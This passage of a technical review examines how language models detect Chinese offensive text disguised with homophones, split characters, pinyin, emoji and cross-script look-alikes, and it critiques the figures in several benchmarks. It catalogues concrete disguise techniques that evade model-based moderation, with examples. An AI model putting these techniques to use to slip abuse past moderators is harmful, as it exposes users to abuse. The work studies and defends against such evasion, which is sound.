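Better speech recognition would reduce errors before they reach a language model, but recognition of Chinese still lags behind that of English. In *Back to Basics* (2026), word error rates for accented and older speakers were substantially higher in Chinese than in English, where they stayed in the low single digits. The Chinese results also depended on the wording of the transcription instruction. For accented speech, the error rate had a standard deviation of 13.7 points across wordings, compared with at most 0.6 for English.

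## Homophones: training and testing large language models

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, trained language models to recognize abusive posts disguised with homophones. They started with the Chinese Offensive Language Dataset (COLD), a 2022 collection of about 37,000 texts on race, gender and region. COLD has few disguised words, so they wrote a program to add some.

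### Building HED-COLD

Wu and colleagues altered 10,000 sentences from COLD to create HED-COLD (HED stands for Homophone-Enhanced Dataset). To imitate what people type, they took the substitutes from Google's Chinese input software, keeping up to three suggestions for each word. One sentence has 较育 for 教育 ("education", both *jiào yù*), and another has 厉志 for 励志 ("inspiring", both *lì zhì*). Some substitutes only sound similar, such as 东百 (*dōng bǎi*) for 东北 (*dōng běi*, "north-east"). They also queried the software with Wubi codes, which are based on the components of characters, so their list of substitutes may include words that resemble the original more in shape than in sound.

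The program then changed the order of clauses in some sentences. In a harmless sentence about an injury to the basketball player Jeremy Lin, it moved the words for "is really over" from the beginning to the end.

Finally, a sentence encoder scored how similar each altered sentence was to its original, and the program discarded pairs that scored below 0.6. Three linguists helped set this threshold by checking 30% of the pairs. In a later check of a random 10% of pairs, about 96% had kept their meaning and tone. As in Liu and colleagues' attack tests, the filter may have removed sentences that people could still read, which would make HED-COLD a milder test.

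The finished set has 5,113 offensive and 4,887 harmless sentences, of which 7,000 are for training and development and 3,000 for testing. The program also altered the harmless sentences, so a model can't do well on this set by treating every odd homophone as a sign of abuse.

### Training on pairs of sentences

Wu and colleagues call their method "homophone-aware pretraining", but it uses labelled examples and is a form of fine-tuning. The model first reads an original sentence and produces a judgement and an interpretation of its meaning. It then reads the altered version, and training pushes it towards the same judgement and interpretation. To make moderation fast, the team reduced the output to a single label. An added layer turns the model's internal representation of the text into a number z, and a sigmoid function converts that into a probability that the text is offensive:

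p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each altered text has the same label as its original. The training set combined 25,726 ordinary COLD texts with the 7,000 altered ones. The team used LoRA, which leaves a model's existing weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. Training ran for 3,000 steps of 16 texts each, or about one and a half passes through the data.

The model never receives pinyin. Wu and colleagues argue that the pairs teach it to connect written form, sound and meaning, as a reader does when they see 马 (*mǎ*, "horse") where 妈 (*mā*, "mum") belongs. But a model could get the labels right by memorizing that 较育 stands for 教育. The substitutions in the training and test sentences come from the same dictionary, which has at most three substitutes per word, so a good score on HED-COLD doesn't show whether the model learned the sounds or memorized the pairs.

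### Scores on COLD and HED-COLD

The team trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open large language model from Alibaba, along with BERT and a Chinese version of RoBERTa. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five runs, after fine-tuning on COLD alone and on COLD with the altered sentences.

| Model | COLD test: COLD only | COLD test: with altered text | HED-COLD test: COLD only | HED-COLD test: with altered text |
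|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.3% | 82.1% | 52.4% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 82.7% | 72.3% | 85.8% |
| BERT | 81.5% | 82.2% | 80.7% | 82.8% |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 82.4% | 83.8% | 81.4% | 83.7% |

The homophones had little effect on most models trained on COLD alone. Three of the four scored only about one point lower on HED-COLD than on the ordinary test set. Adding altered text to the training data raised BERT's and RoBERTa's HED-COLD scores by about two points.

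The Qwen models gained far more, but they also gained 9 and 26 points on unaltered text. Their starting scores were poor. Qwen2.5-3B labelled most harmless texts offensive, while BERT, a much smaller model, did well with the same data. Much of the improvement probably comes from correcting this poor initial performance.

The team's own tests of the method's parts support this. When they left out the homophones and kept the other steps, Qwen2.5-7B reached 80.2% accuracy on HED-COLD, compared with 72.3% for ordinary training and 85.8% for the full method. The homophones therefore account for less than half of the gain. Leaving out the similarity filter lowered accuracy the most, to 74.9%.

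The paper emphasizes a larger number, a rise in Qwen2.5-7B's F1 on HED-COLD from 0.653 to 0.876. These two scores don't seem to measure the same thing. If A is accuracy, P precision and R recall, the share s of test texts in the class being counted follows from the errors:

1 − A = s(1 − R) + sR(1/P − 1)

The first term is the missed texts and the second is the false alarms. On the COLD test, the published figures give an s of about 40% for every model trained on COLD alone, but about 60% for the two Qwen models with the added training. Since the test set is the same, the Qwen scores after the added training were probably calculated with harmless texts as the class to find. Recalculated for offensive texts, Qwen2.5-7B's F1 on HED-COLD would be about 0.83, which is still a large gain.

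Some of the HED-COLD figures also conflict with the description of the test set, which lists 1,526 offensive texts out of 3,000. With a recall of 96.6%, Qwen2.5-3B would have caught 1,474 of them, but its precision of 45.3% would then mean that it flagged about 3,250 texts, more than the set contains. Accuracy is the safer measure here because it doesn't depend on which class is treated as positive, but the makeup of the test set remains uncertain.

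All the models with the added training except RoBERTa did better on altered text than on ordinary text, which is odd, because disguising a word shouldn't make it easier to judge. The two test sets contain different sentences, and the filter may have kept easier ones. Wu and colleagues also don't say whether the COLD training data included the originals of any HED-COLD test sentences. If it did, the models had already seen those sentences undisguised.

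The remaining errors include both misses and false alarms. A model missed a disguised insult that used rare slang, and flagged a harmless remark that East Asians like youthful faces, in which 婴儿废 replaced 婴儿肥 ("baby fat"). The team attributes the false alarm to oversensitivity to altered words about race.

### ToxiCloakCN: a test from another team

ToxiCloakCN provides a stronger test because its substitutions come from a different program. Xiao, Hu and colleagues published it in 2024 to test whether large language models could detect offensive Chinese text disguised with homophones or emoji. The homophone version replaces characters with others that have the same pinyin, ignoring tones, and a base version leaves the text unaltered. Every model they tested did substantially worse on disguised text.

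Wu and colleagues fine-tuned six models and tested them on the base and homophone versions. The table shows the models' scores multiplied by 100. Wu and colleagues don't name the measure for this comparison, but their main measure is F1.

| Model | Base: COLD only | Homophones: COLD only | Base: with altered text | Homophones: with altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLDetector | 62.5 | 56.6 | 64.7 | 65.8 |
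| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 | 59.9 | 69.3 | 70.2 |
| Mistral | 69.1 | 54.7 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 70.0 | 65.0 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.8 | 60.3 | 69.7 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.3 | 62.4 | 70.1 | 72.5 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the models scored 5 to 14 points lower on homophones than on unaltered text. The added training removed this gap, raising scores by 7 to 17 points on homophones and by about two points at most on unaltered text. Because the gain is specific to disguised text, this is the best evidence that the method works. It also shows that the training is useful beyond the team's own dictionary of substitutes.

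Here too, every model ended up slightly better on disguised text than on plain text. This pattern would appear if the models had learned to treat strange homophones as suspicious and the abusive texts in the test were altered more heavily than the harmless ones. Wu and colleagues don't report precision or recall for ToxiCloakCN, so their results can't rule this out. They also don't report scores on the emoji version.

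### PCR-ToxiCN: posts that people wrote

Guo, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Pronunciation* that substitutions made by matching pinyin automatically are simple and predictable, whereas users invent looser ones. Their dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, contains 500 comments from the social media platform RedNote (Xiaohongshu), half offensive and half harmless. PCR stands for "phonetic cloaking replacement", their term for disguising words by sound. Three native speakers labelled each comment independently, with an agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.815, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team left out comments that were unclear without context.

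The harmless comments contain sound-based replacements too, mostly jokes and typing errors. These examples come from that half of the set:

| Replacement | Posts in the set | Harmless example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 352 | 我不李姐 ("I not Miss Li") | 李姐 stands for 理解 (*lǐ jiě*, "understand"): "I don't understand" |
| Letters | 87 | 人见人eye | *eye* stands for 爱 (*ài*, "love"): "everyone who sees the child loves them" |
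| Digits | 32 | 88 | *bā bā* stands for 拜拜 (*bài bài*): "bye-bye" |
| Mixed | 29 | 能不能给我1个鸡会 | 鸡会 ("chicken" plus "meeting") stands for 机会 (*jī huì*): "Can you give me a chance?" |

Guo and colleagues tested seven models without further training. They told the ordinary models that the text might contain homophones. The table gives F1 scores for those models when asked only for a judgement, when asked to reason step by step first, and when given text with toneless pinyin added. The team tried pinyin with only two models.

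| Model | Plain request | Step by step | With pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.533 | 0.651 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.615 | 0.562 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.559 | 0.510 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.627 | 0.545 | 0.668 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.662 | 0.616 | – |

The best F1 score was 0.672, from o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. QwQ-32B, a similar model, scored 0.670. Because half the comments were offensive, a program that flagged every comment would do almost as well, scoring 0.667 (50% precision and 100% recall). But F1 penalizes cautious models, and o3-mini classified 73.4% of the comments correctly, compared with 50% for flagging everything.

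The models mainly erred by missing offensive comments. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only 6 of the 250 harmless comments but missed 141 of the 250 offensive ones. Offensive comments were hardest to detect when characters were replaced with other Chinese characters. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.574 on these replacements, compared with 0.891 when letters were used. Its scores on digits and mixed replacements were 0.741 and 0.875, but those groups contain only 13 and 18 offensive comments.

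Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the F1 of all five ordinary models. For Qwen2.5-72B, false alarms fell from 38 to 15, but missed insults rose from 104 to 132. One insult was disguised as "This building is sheltered from the wind", and GPT-4o's reasoning described it as an ordinary statement and reported no homophones. The model used the extra steps to justify the literal reading, and the prompt did not make it sound out the words.

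Step-by-step prompting did worse than the plain request, but adding pinyin more than made up for the loss. Compared with the plain request, GPT-4o caught 16 more offensive comments and Qwen2.5-32B caught 14 more, with three and two more false alarms, respectively. Xiao and colleagues had earlier judged pinyin prompts ineffective on ToxiCloakCN. The improvement was modest, since GPT-4o still missed half of the offensive comments. Dropping the tones may matter, because many disguises change only the tone and so match the original exactly in toneless pinyin.

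The scores on PCR-ToxiCN don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the disguised words, because Guo and colleagues didn't test the models on the same comments with the intended words restored. Some of the insults might be hard to judge even then.

### From generated homophones to real posts

Wu and colleagues' training could be evaluated with Guo and colleagues' test, but neither group did this. Wu and colleagues tested their models only on text altered by programs, and Guo and colleagues changed only the instructions given to existing models. Their results therefore don't show whether training on generated homophones helps with posts like those on RedNote.

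There are reasons to expect some benefit. The improvement on ToxiCloakCN shows that training with one program's substitutes can help against another's. HED-COLD mainly replaces Chinese characters with others that sound similar, which is also the kind of change that untrained models handle worst in PCR-ToxiCN. HED-COLD lacks replacements by letters, but this may matter less because models already recognize most of them.

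Earlier results from smaller models suggest that the benefit of such training would be limited. Training with random homophones recovered little of the accuracy that models lost on READIN's real errors, and RoCBert outperformed other models by much less on messages that users had disguised than under some generated attacks. HED-COLD's substitutes are more realistic than random homophones because they come from input software, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionary may miss informal expressions and characters with several pronunciations.

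Running the retrained models on the 500 RedNote comments would test this directly, as long as the harmless comments are scored separately. After extra training, the models might catch more insults but also flag harmless comments such as 我不李姐, as happened with the remark about baby fat. GPT-4o raised only six false alarms, which would be hard to match. With only 250 comments of each kind, the test could detect a large gain but not a difference of two or three points.

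### How much large models know about Chinese sounds

Large models can usually state how a character is pronounced. For Phun-Bench, Yue and colleagues asked models for the pinyin of characters with a single reading. On the second tier of the official character list, which contains less frequent but still common characters, GPT-4o was 99.0% correct and DeepSeek-R1 99.7%, while three university students averaged 72%. The models have more trouble using this knowledge without being told to, as the idiom test described earlier showed.

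One test used puns to measure whether models could find an altered phrase and recover the original. For example, a sentence about cooking uses 多多益膳, in which 膳 ("meals") replaces the last character of 多多益善 ("the more the better"). All the models found the altered phrase at least 90% of the time, but they were much worse at recovering the original. GPT-4o did so in 71.2% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 81.3% and the small Llama 3.2 3B in 15.2%. In moderation, a model may therefore notice that a phrase is strange without recognizing it as an insult.

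Larger models are better at recovering idioms from homophones, especially when they reason first. Yue and colleagues tested eight versions of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Without reasoning, accuracy rose from 0% for the smallest to 37% for the largest, and with reasoning it rose from 0% to 98%. In their written reasoning, the models typically convert the characters to pinyin and then search for a phrase with that sound. They can still choose the wrong characters. Qwen3-8B converted 案怖臼颁 to the right syllables but answered 安步就班 instead of the idiom 按部就班 ("to follow the set order").

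Even the largest Qwen3 model, with reasoning on, wrote a sentence that rhymed on its last two syllables only 24% of the time. The newest models Phun-Bench tests date from 2025, and later ones may well do better, given the effect of size and reasoning.

### Restoring internet homophones

The idioms in Phun-Bench are artificial, but *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 365 homophones that people use on the platforms Weibo and Tieba. Examples are 蕉绿 ("banana green") for 焦虑 ("anxiety", *jiāo lǜ*) and 鸭梨 ("pear", *yā lí*) for 压力 ("pressure", *yā lì*). The models had to give the original word.

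Popular slang may simply be in a model's training data, so the team made four variants of each homophone. They replaced one character or all of them, either with exact homophones or with characters that differ in tone. For 鸭梨, the variants are 鸭黎, 鸦黎, 鸭莉 and 讶利. A model that knows only that 鸭梨 means "pressure" would fail on these, while one that works from the sound could still succeed. To measure this, the team took the set C of homophones that a model restored correctly and calculated the consistency ratio:

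CR = (1/|C|) Σ (correctly restored variants of X) / 4

The sum runs over every homophone X in C. If a model restores 鸭梨 and three of its four variants, that word contributes 0.75. The team treats a low ratio as a sign of memorization.

The table shows the percentage of words restored. In the last four columns, the prompt also included a sentence containing the homophone, either alone or together with pinyin, a request to reason step by step, or worked examples that explain the substitution through its pinyin.

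| Model | Word alone | Variants, average | Sentence | Sentence and pinyin | Step by step | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6 | 6.5 | 29.3 | 26.9 | 27.7 | 40.0 |
| o3-mini | 62.2 | 37.3 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 71.8 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3 | 51.4 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 91.0 |

Every model did worse on the variants, and the two small ones relied most on memory. But the drop probably overstates memorization, because the variants were shown without a surrounding sentence and a string such as 讶利 could stand for several words. The team didn't test people on the variants, so we don't know how many have a clear answer.

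All four models were worse at restoring a homophone that is itself a real word, like 鸭梨, than a meaningless string like 蕉绿. This fits the failure on the building that was "sheltered from the wind", because a model is less likely to arrive at another meaning when the literal one is plausible.

Pinyin didn't help here, which seems to contradict PCR-ToxiCN, but differences between the tests could explain it. Ma, Feng and colleagues supplied pinyin with tones, so the pinyin for 鸭梨 and 压力 didn't match, and many of the internet homophones also differ from the original in a vowel or consonant. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reason before answering and may work out the pinyin themselves, while the small models may be unable to use it. In Phun-Bench, where pinyin helped most, it replaced the misleading characters instead of appearing beside them.

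The results on reasoning are more consistent. Simply asking the models to think step by step lowered the scores of three of the four, as it did on PCR-ToxiCN. One model restored 非珠牛 as 非主流 ("non-mainstream") from the word alone, but answered 非洲鼓 ("African drum") when it reasoned step by step. Worked examples that sounded out the words raised every model's score.

DeepSeek-V3 wrote the example sentences with the original words, and homophones replaced those words afterwards, which may make the sentences easier than real posts. In a small check on 100 real Weibo sentences covering ten homophones, DeepSeek-R1 restored 99% and Qwen2.5-7B restored 64% when given the worked examples. On generated sentences for the same words, they restored 100% and 80%, respectively.

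C²TU, the method from *Breaking the Cloak!*, gets its candidate words from a homophone graph, so it does not rely on the language model to identify how words are pronounced. But a graph of Chinese characters alone would miss the letters or digits used in 148 of the 500 comments in PCR-ToxiCN.

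## Altered character shapes and current large language models

*Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests whether large language models can detect abuse disguised by eight kinds of change, including homophones. Its dataset, CNTP, starts from 2,533 toxic and 2,696 harmless sentences from an older collection, ToxiCN. GPT-4o-mini picked out the toxic words, and a program then altered only those, about 28% of the characters on average. Four native speakers judged that GPT-4o-mini had picked the right words in 98.6% of cases. They also scored the altered sentences for readability from 1 to 5, and the team discarded any below 3. This left 20,087 altered sentences, all toxic.

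The changes follow three strategies, based on a character's shape, sound or meaning. The table shows how often nine models, instructed in Chinese, marked the sentences as toxic, with the average and range across the models.

| Change | Example | Readability | Detected, average | Detected, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 86.2% | 72.5–91.8% |
| Shape: glyph-similar substitution | 池 → 也 | 3.7 | 69.3% | 59.6–85.9% |
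| Shape: character splitting | 精 → 米青 | 3.5 | 69.4% | 56.0–83.0% |
| Shape: traditional character | 乐 → 樂 | 4.5 | 89.7% | 81.3–94.9% |
| Sound: first letters of the pinyin | 杀人 ("kill someone") → SR | 3.5 | 56.5% | 41.7–79.1% |
| Sound: full pinyin | 打人 ("hit someone") → *da ren* | 4.4 | 79.4% | 60.0–94.0% |
| Sound: homophone substitution | 歪瓜裂枣 → 外挂列早 | 4.2 | 51.3% | 39.0–68.1% |
| Meaning: shuffled characters | 计算 → 算计 | 3.8 | 77.5% | 63.8–89.9% |
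| Meaning: emoji | a skull for 杀 ("kill") | 3.9 | 73.6% | 58.4–90.2% |

Homophones lowered detection the most and were still easy to read, as in Liu and colleagues' attack tests. Pinyin initials lowered it nearly as much but were much harder to read, since SR could equally stand for 生日 ("birthday"). Look-alikes and split characters lowered detection by about 17 points. In one sentence, 普信男, a mocking term for an overconfident man, became the look-alike 谱言喃, and GPT-4o took the sentence as praise for someone who speaks persuasively.

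Traditional characters hardly confused the models, which were presumably trained on a lot of text from Taiwan and Hong Kong. GPT-4o even detected more toxic sentences when they contained traditional characters (93.7%) than when they didn't (81.3%). Yang and colleagues suggest that such changes make models more sensitive to harmful content. A model that treated any unusual character as a sign of abuse would also show this rise, and the benchmark has no matching set of altered harmless sentences to test this.

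The wording of the instruction affected detection rates as much as many of the alterations did. An English instruction lowered GPT-4o's average detection rate on altered text from 72.6% to 44.3%. A longer Chinese instruction with examples of ordinary insults lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate on look-alikes from 61.8% to 34.9%. Homophones had the lowest or second-lowest rate for every model with instructions in either language, so the ranking of the alterations is more reliable than the rates.

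### What a few altered examples achieved

Yang and colleagues tried to improve detection without large-scale training. They tested three of the eight changes: character splitting, pinyin initials and emoji. In one experiment, they added ten examples of each kind to the prompt, with labels and short explanations. In another, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10, 20 or 40 examples. In an appendix, they used a prompt to instruct the model to look for possible abuse, restore the altered words, and then judge the restored sentence. The prompt included examples such as 氵查 for 渣 ("scum").

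The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results. False alarms are the share of harmless sentences that the model marked as toxic.

| Method | Split characters detected | Pinyin initials detected | Emoji detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.7% |
| Ten examples of each kind in the prompt | 87.1% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.0% |
| Three-step prompt | 97.3% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 3.2% |
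| Fine-tuned on 10 examples | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuned on 20 examples | 97.9% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 32.8% |
| Fine-tuned on 40 examples | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 31.3% |

Fine-tuning gave the highest detection rates but made false alarms about eleven times as common as with the plain prompt. If a platform received 10,000 posts, of which 100 were toxic and contained split characters, the model would catch 59 of the toxic posts with the plain prompt and wrongly flag about 270 harmless ones. With the three-step prompt, it would catch 97 and wrongly flag about 310. After fine-tuning on ten examples, it would catch 98 but wrongly flag about 3,030.

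With the two kinds of sentence weighted equally, fine-tuning on ten examples raised accuracy on split characters from 78% to 84%, while examples in the prompt raised it to 92%. With emoji, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 85% to 82%.

The training was too short to teach the model much about characters. With the reported batch size of 16 and three passes through the data, ten examples would have produced only three updates to the model's weights, at a tenth of the default learning rate. The model probably learned mainly to answer "toxic" more readily. The team doesn't report how many training examples were harmless. If most were toxic, a model could reduce its training error just by flagging more text, and adding altered harmless sentences might prevent this. HED-COLD, where half of the altered sentences are harmless, did not make models less accurate on ordinary text. But it was also far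 larger and used a different kind of change, so the label mix is only a possible explanation.

People also checked whether the models understood the altered words. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini misinterpreted 73% of the split characters, 60% of the initials and 30% of the emoji. After fine-tuning, the rates were 74%, 63% and 43%. The three-step prompt lowered them to 48%, 39% and 13%. Each figure seems to come from only about 30 texts, since the unrounded 73.33% and 74.07% match 22 out of 30 and 20 out of 27. The team gives no figure for the plain prompt, so it is unclear whether the examples improved understanding.

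A model can misread a post and still label it correctly. One post compares someone to a monkey (猴, split into 犭侯) and says that people discriminate against him (歧视, split into 止支礻见). With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini read the first word as 狗 ("dog") and the second as a word for a prostitute. It was right to flag the post, but it did so because of an insult the post did not contain. After fine-tuning, the model still read insults into posts, which produced false alarms. For example, it flagged an admiring post about someone who runs five kilometres a day because the writer joked that their own legs would break.

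The three-step prompt succeeded, whereas plain requests for step-by-step reasoning had failed on PCR-ToxiCN. It listed the disguises to look for and had the model restore the original words before making a judgement, much like the worked examples that helped models restore internet homophones. But the prompt described the same three kinds of change used in the tests, and no experiment included homophones or an unseen perturbation.

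GPT-4o-mini's baseline figures are also inconsistent. Its reported detection and false-alarm rates imply an F1 score of about 0.9 on unaltered text and 0.8 on altered text, but the paper gives 0.60. A score that low would normally mean a false-alarm rate well above 2.7%. The rise in false alarms after fine-tuning is probably real, because the team measured all the versions on the dataset's harmless sentences, but the baseline rate is uncertain.

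### Altering the decisive words or the rest

CNTP changes only the toxic words, so it can't show whether models fail because they misread those words or because the text as a whole looks strange. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *SinoGlyphBench*. They took 980 texts from CNTP, PCR-ToxiCN and a third collection, and marked the words that decide each label, such as an insult or the name of its target. Each text has four versions: the original, one with changes to the decisive words, one with changes to the other words, and one with changes to both. In a subset of 157 texts, the decisive words and the other words contain equal numbers of replaceable characters.

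The team altered characters in two ways. Character splitting writes 加 ("add") as its halves, 力口. Cross-script substitution also splits a character but replaces some of its parts with look-alikes from other scripts, so 加 becomes カロ, the Japanese katakana letters *ka* and *ro*.

Twelve models then sorted the texts into four classes. Hostile texts attack a social group, and abusive texts insult without targeting one. Both count as harmful. The other two classes are benign and, for texts too unclear to judge, context-dependent. The models were much newer than CNTP's and included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

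Besides accuracy, Wang and colleagues measured how many correct decisions survive an alteration. If q₀(i) is 1 when the model labels the original of text i correctly and 0 otherwise, and q(i) is the same for the altered version, the share retained is

retention = Σ q₀(i) q(i) / Σ q₀(i)

Across 176,916 pairs of original and altered inputs, accuracy fell by 5.0 percentage points. The share of harmful texts that models missed rose by 6.1 points, and false alarms on other texts rose by 4.7 points. The table shows the effect of location, with 95% confidence intervals for retention.

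| Words changed | Fall in accuracy | Correct decisions retained |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive words only | 4.4 points | 77.3% (75.5–79.1) |
| Other words only | 2.1 points | 81.6% (79.9–83.1) |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% (66.0–70.4) |
| All versions together | 5.0 points | 75.7% (74.0–77.4) |

Altering the decisive words reduced accuracy about twice as much as altering the rest of the text. The number of altered characters explains little of this difference, because adjusting for it only narrowed the gap from 2.0 points to 1.8. When both the decisive words and the rest were altered, the share of harmful texts that models missed rose by 12.5 points. A model can often work out an altered insult from readable surrounding text, but it loses this help when the surrounding text is altered too.

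False alarms rose by 5.1 points when the changes affected the decisive words and by 4.8 when they affected the others. The models had received no robustness training, so altered characters alone can make harmless text look harmful. Accuracy on benign texts fell from 89.4% to 78.3%. Only about half of that drop came from texts labelled harmful, and nearly all the rest came from texts labelled "context-dependent", which would not normally lead a platform to remove a post. Wang and colleagues warn moderators against treating unusual writing as a violation, since dialect, creative typography and ordinary noise can look the same.

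Results also varied widely around the average from model to model. In the 157-text subset, with text input, a plain prompt and split characters in both regions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview retained 98.1% of its correct decisions and GPT-5.5 retained 83.0%, but Intern-S1-Pro, a very large open model, retained only 51.9%. With cross-script substitution, the figures were 91.5%, 66.7% and 43.3%. Models therefore seem able to withstand split characters without special input features, though Gemini's developers have not published enough about its training to explain its lead.

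### Disputed labels and ordinary variation

Many of the models' errors in SinoGlyphBench were unrelated to the altered characters. The models agreed with the reference label on only about half of the original texts, with rates of 51.2% for hostile texts, 29.6% for abusive ones and 5.9% for context-dependent ones. Two people who independently labelled all 980 texts also often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.333, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. On 100 texts that received a fuller check, kappa was 0.462. The team later reviewed and reconciled all the labels but did not report how well a new annotator would agree with the final ones.

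Some of the original texts were already disguised, because the team took them from CNTP and PCR-ToxiCN and kept existing alterations. For example, the "original" insult 傻杯 already used a milder homophone for its second character. SinoGlyphBench therefore measures the effect of adding shape changes to text that may already contain other changes.

Comparing each text with its own altered version removes much of this problem, since both have the same label. But the retention figure doesn't count wrong answers that became right. If models were right on 50.3% of the originals and lost 24.3% of those correct answers, accuracy should have fallen by 12.2 points. It fell by only 5.0 because newly correct answers added back about 7.2 points. Some of these gains were probably accidental. Accuracy on context-dependent texts rose from 5.9% to 10.1%, perhaps because the models became less sure of texts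 they had previously misjudged.

Models also sometimes give different answers to the same input. If a model labels a borderline text correctly 60% of the time, only 60% of its correct answers to that text would stay correct on a second run. Wang and colleagues don't report how many correct answers stay correct when the original texts are run again, which would show how much of the 24.3% loss is due to altered characters. Random variation is less likely to explain the fall in accuracy and the rises in both kinds of error, because it should raise each measure as often as it lowers it.

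The published tables allow a partial estimate of how much results vary between runs. The team seems to have run each original in the 157-text subset twice, once for comparison with split characters and once for comparison with cross-script substitution. The retention percentages fit only certain whole numbers of correct answers. For DeepSeek V4 Flash with the plain text prompt, they imply 103 correct originals in one run and 109 in the other. Across the twelve models, the two counts differ by an average of two texts (1.3 percentage points) and by at most 3.8 points. More than 1.3% of the decisions may have changed, because two runs can have similar totals but disagree about individual texts.

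Studies of repeated runs suggest that the share could be much larger. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0, as Wang and colleagues did where possible. Accuracy still differed by up to 15% between identical runs. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6% of navigation questions but only 50% of college mathematics questions. Answers varied more when the outputs were longer. SinoGlyphBench requires a transcription, a restored text and an interpretation before the label, so small differences can grow before the model reaches its answer. Atil and colleagues tested older models, and two runs will disagree less often than ten, so their figures can't simply be subtracted from the 24.3%.

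Wang and colleagues also used the longer output to find where each answer first went wrong. The model misread the visible characters in 24.8% of cases and failed to restore the intended message in 12.0%. In another 32.8%, it restored the message but chose the wrong label. In one successful case, GPT-5.5 turned 口那来的傻木不 back into 哪来的傻杯 ("Where did this stupid jerk come from?") and correctly called it abusive. The shares depend on how closely the model's reading must match the text, with misreadings ranging from 16.7% under a looser threshold to 33.8% under a stricter one. Wang and colleagues give no such breakdown for the original texts. Since the models also disagreed with half of the labels on the originals, many of the wrong judgements probably had little to do with the alterations.

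### Could people read the altered text?

Two annotators saw 572 altered forms without context and identified the original character for 99.13% of them, which is strong evidence that the chosen alterations are legible. They identified 99.08% of the split characters and all the cross-script forms. But these rounded percentages imply that only about 30 of the 572 forms were cross-script, so the perfect score comes from a small sample. In a separate comparison of 200 pairs, annotators preferred the cross-script version in 148 and the split version in 20.

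Reading an isolated character is also easier than reading a whole post in which many characters are split into parts, because the reader of a post has to work out where each character begins and ends. The annotators also knew that the characters had been altered. Wang and colleagues did not ask people to label the altered texts as harmful or harmless, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 5-point loss of accuracy.

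### A warning in the prompt

SinoGlyphBench includes no training and tests only changes to the prompt and how the text is displayed. One prompt warned the model that the text might be deliberately disguised and listed possible methods, including split characters and look-alikes from other scripts. With text input, this prompt raised average retention from 83.6% to 84.6% for character splitting and from 76.2% to 77.6% for cross-script substitution. With image input, the gains were 1.5 and 1.0 points, respectively. Accuracy on the original texts fell by 0.7 points with text input and rose by 0.5 points with image input.

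Gains this small are about the size of the variation between two runs of one model. Averaging over ten or twelve models makes them less likely to be due to chance, but Wang and colleagues give no confidence interval for them. Some models benefited more from the warning. When both regions contained cross-script substitutions, it raised GPT-5.5's retention from 66.7% to 76.8%. The two Intern models' average rose from 54.8% to 63.0% with these substitutions and from 67.0% to 78.0% with split characters.

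The team then added examples of altered characters to the warning, such as 氵木 and ミホ for 沐, and tested this version on the Intern models only. It did worse than the warning alone, at 60.0% for cross-script substitution and 72.4% for split characters. CNTP's examples had worked much better, but they were whole sentences with labels and explanations. SinoGlyphBench also includes altered harmless texts, which CNTP did not, and a model that flags them loses accuracy.

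### Showing the model a picture

Many current models accept images as well as text, which suggests another remedy. As text, カ and 力 are unrelated characters with separate embeddings, but in an image they look nearly the same. A moderation system could convert each post to an image so that the model processes the characters by their shape.

Wang and colleagues tested this with ten models, and the benefit depended on the alteration. With a plain prompt, switching from text to images raised average retention from 76.1% to 80.7% for cross-script substitution but lowered it from 82.6% to 78.1% for character splitting. This makes sense because the image of 力口 still shows two separate characters, and the model must also recognize them. The table shows retention when both regions were altered.

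| Model | Split, text | Split, image | Cross-script, text | Cross-script, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 93.1% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 76.1% |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 82.0% | 67.7% | 66.3% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 58.2% |
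| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.1% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.6% | 50.5% | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 55.9% | 62.8% | 72.8% |
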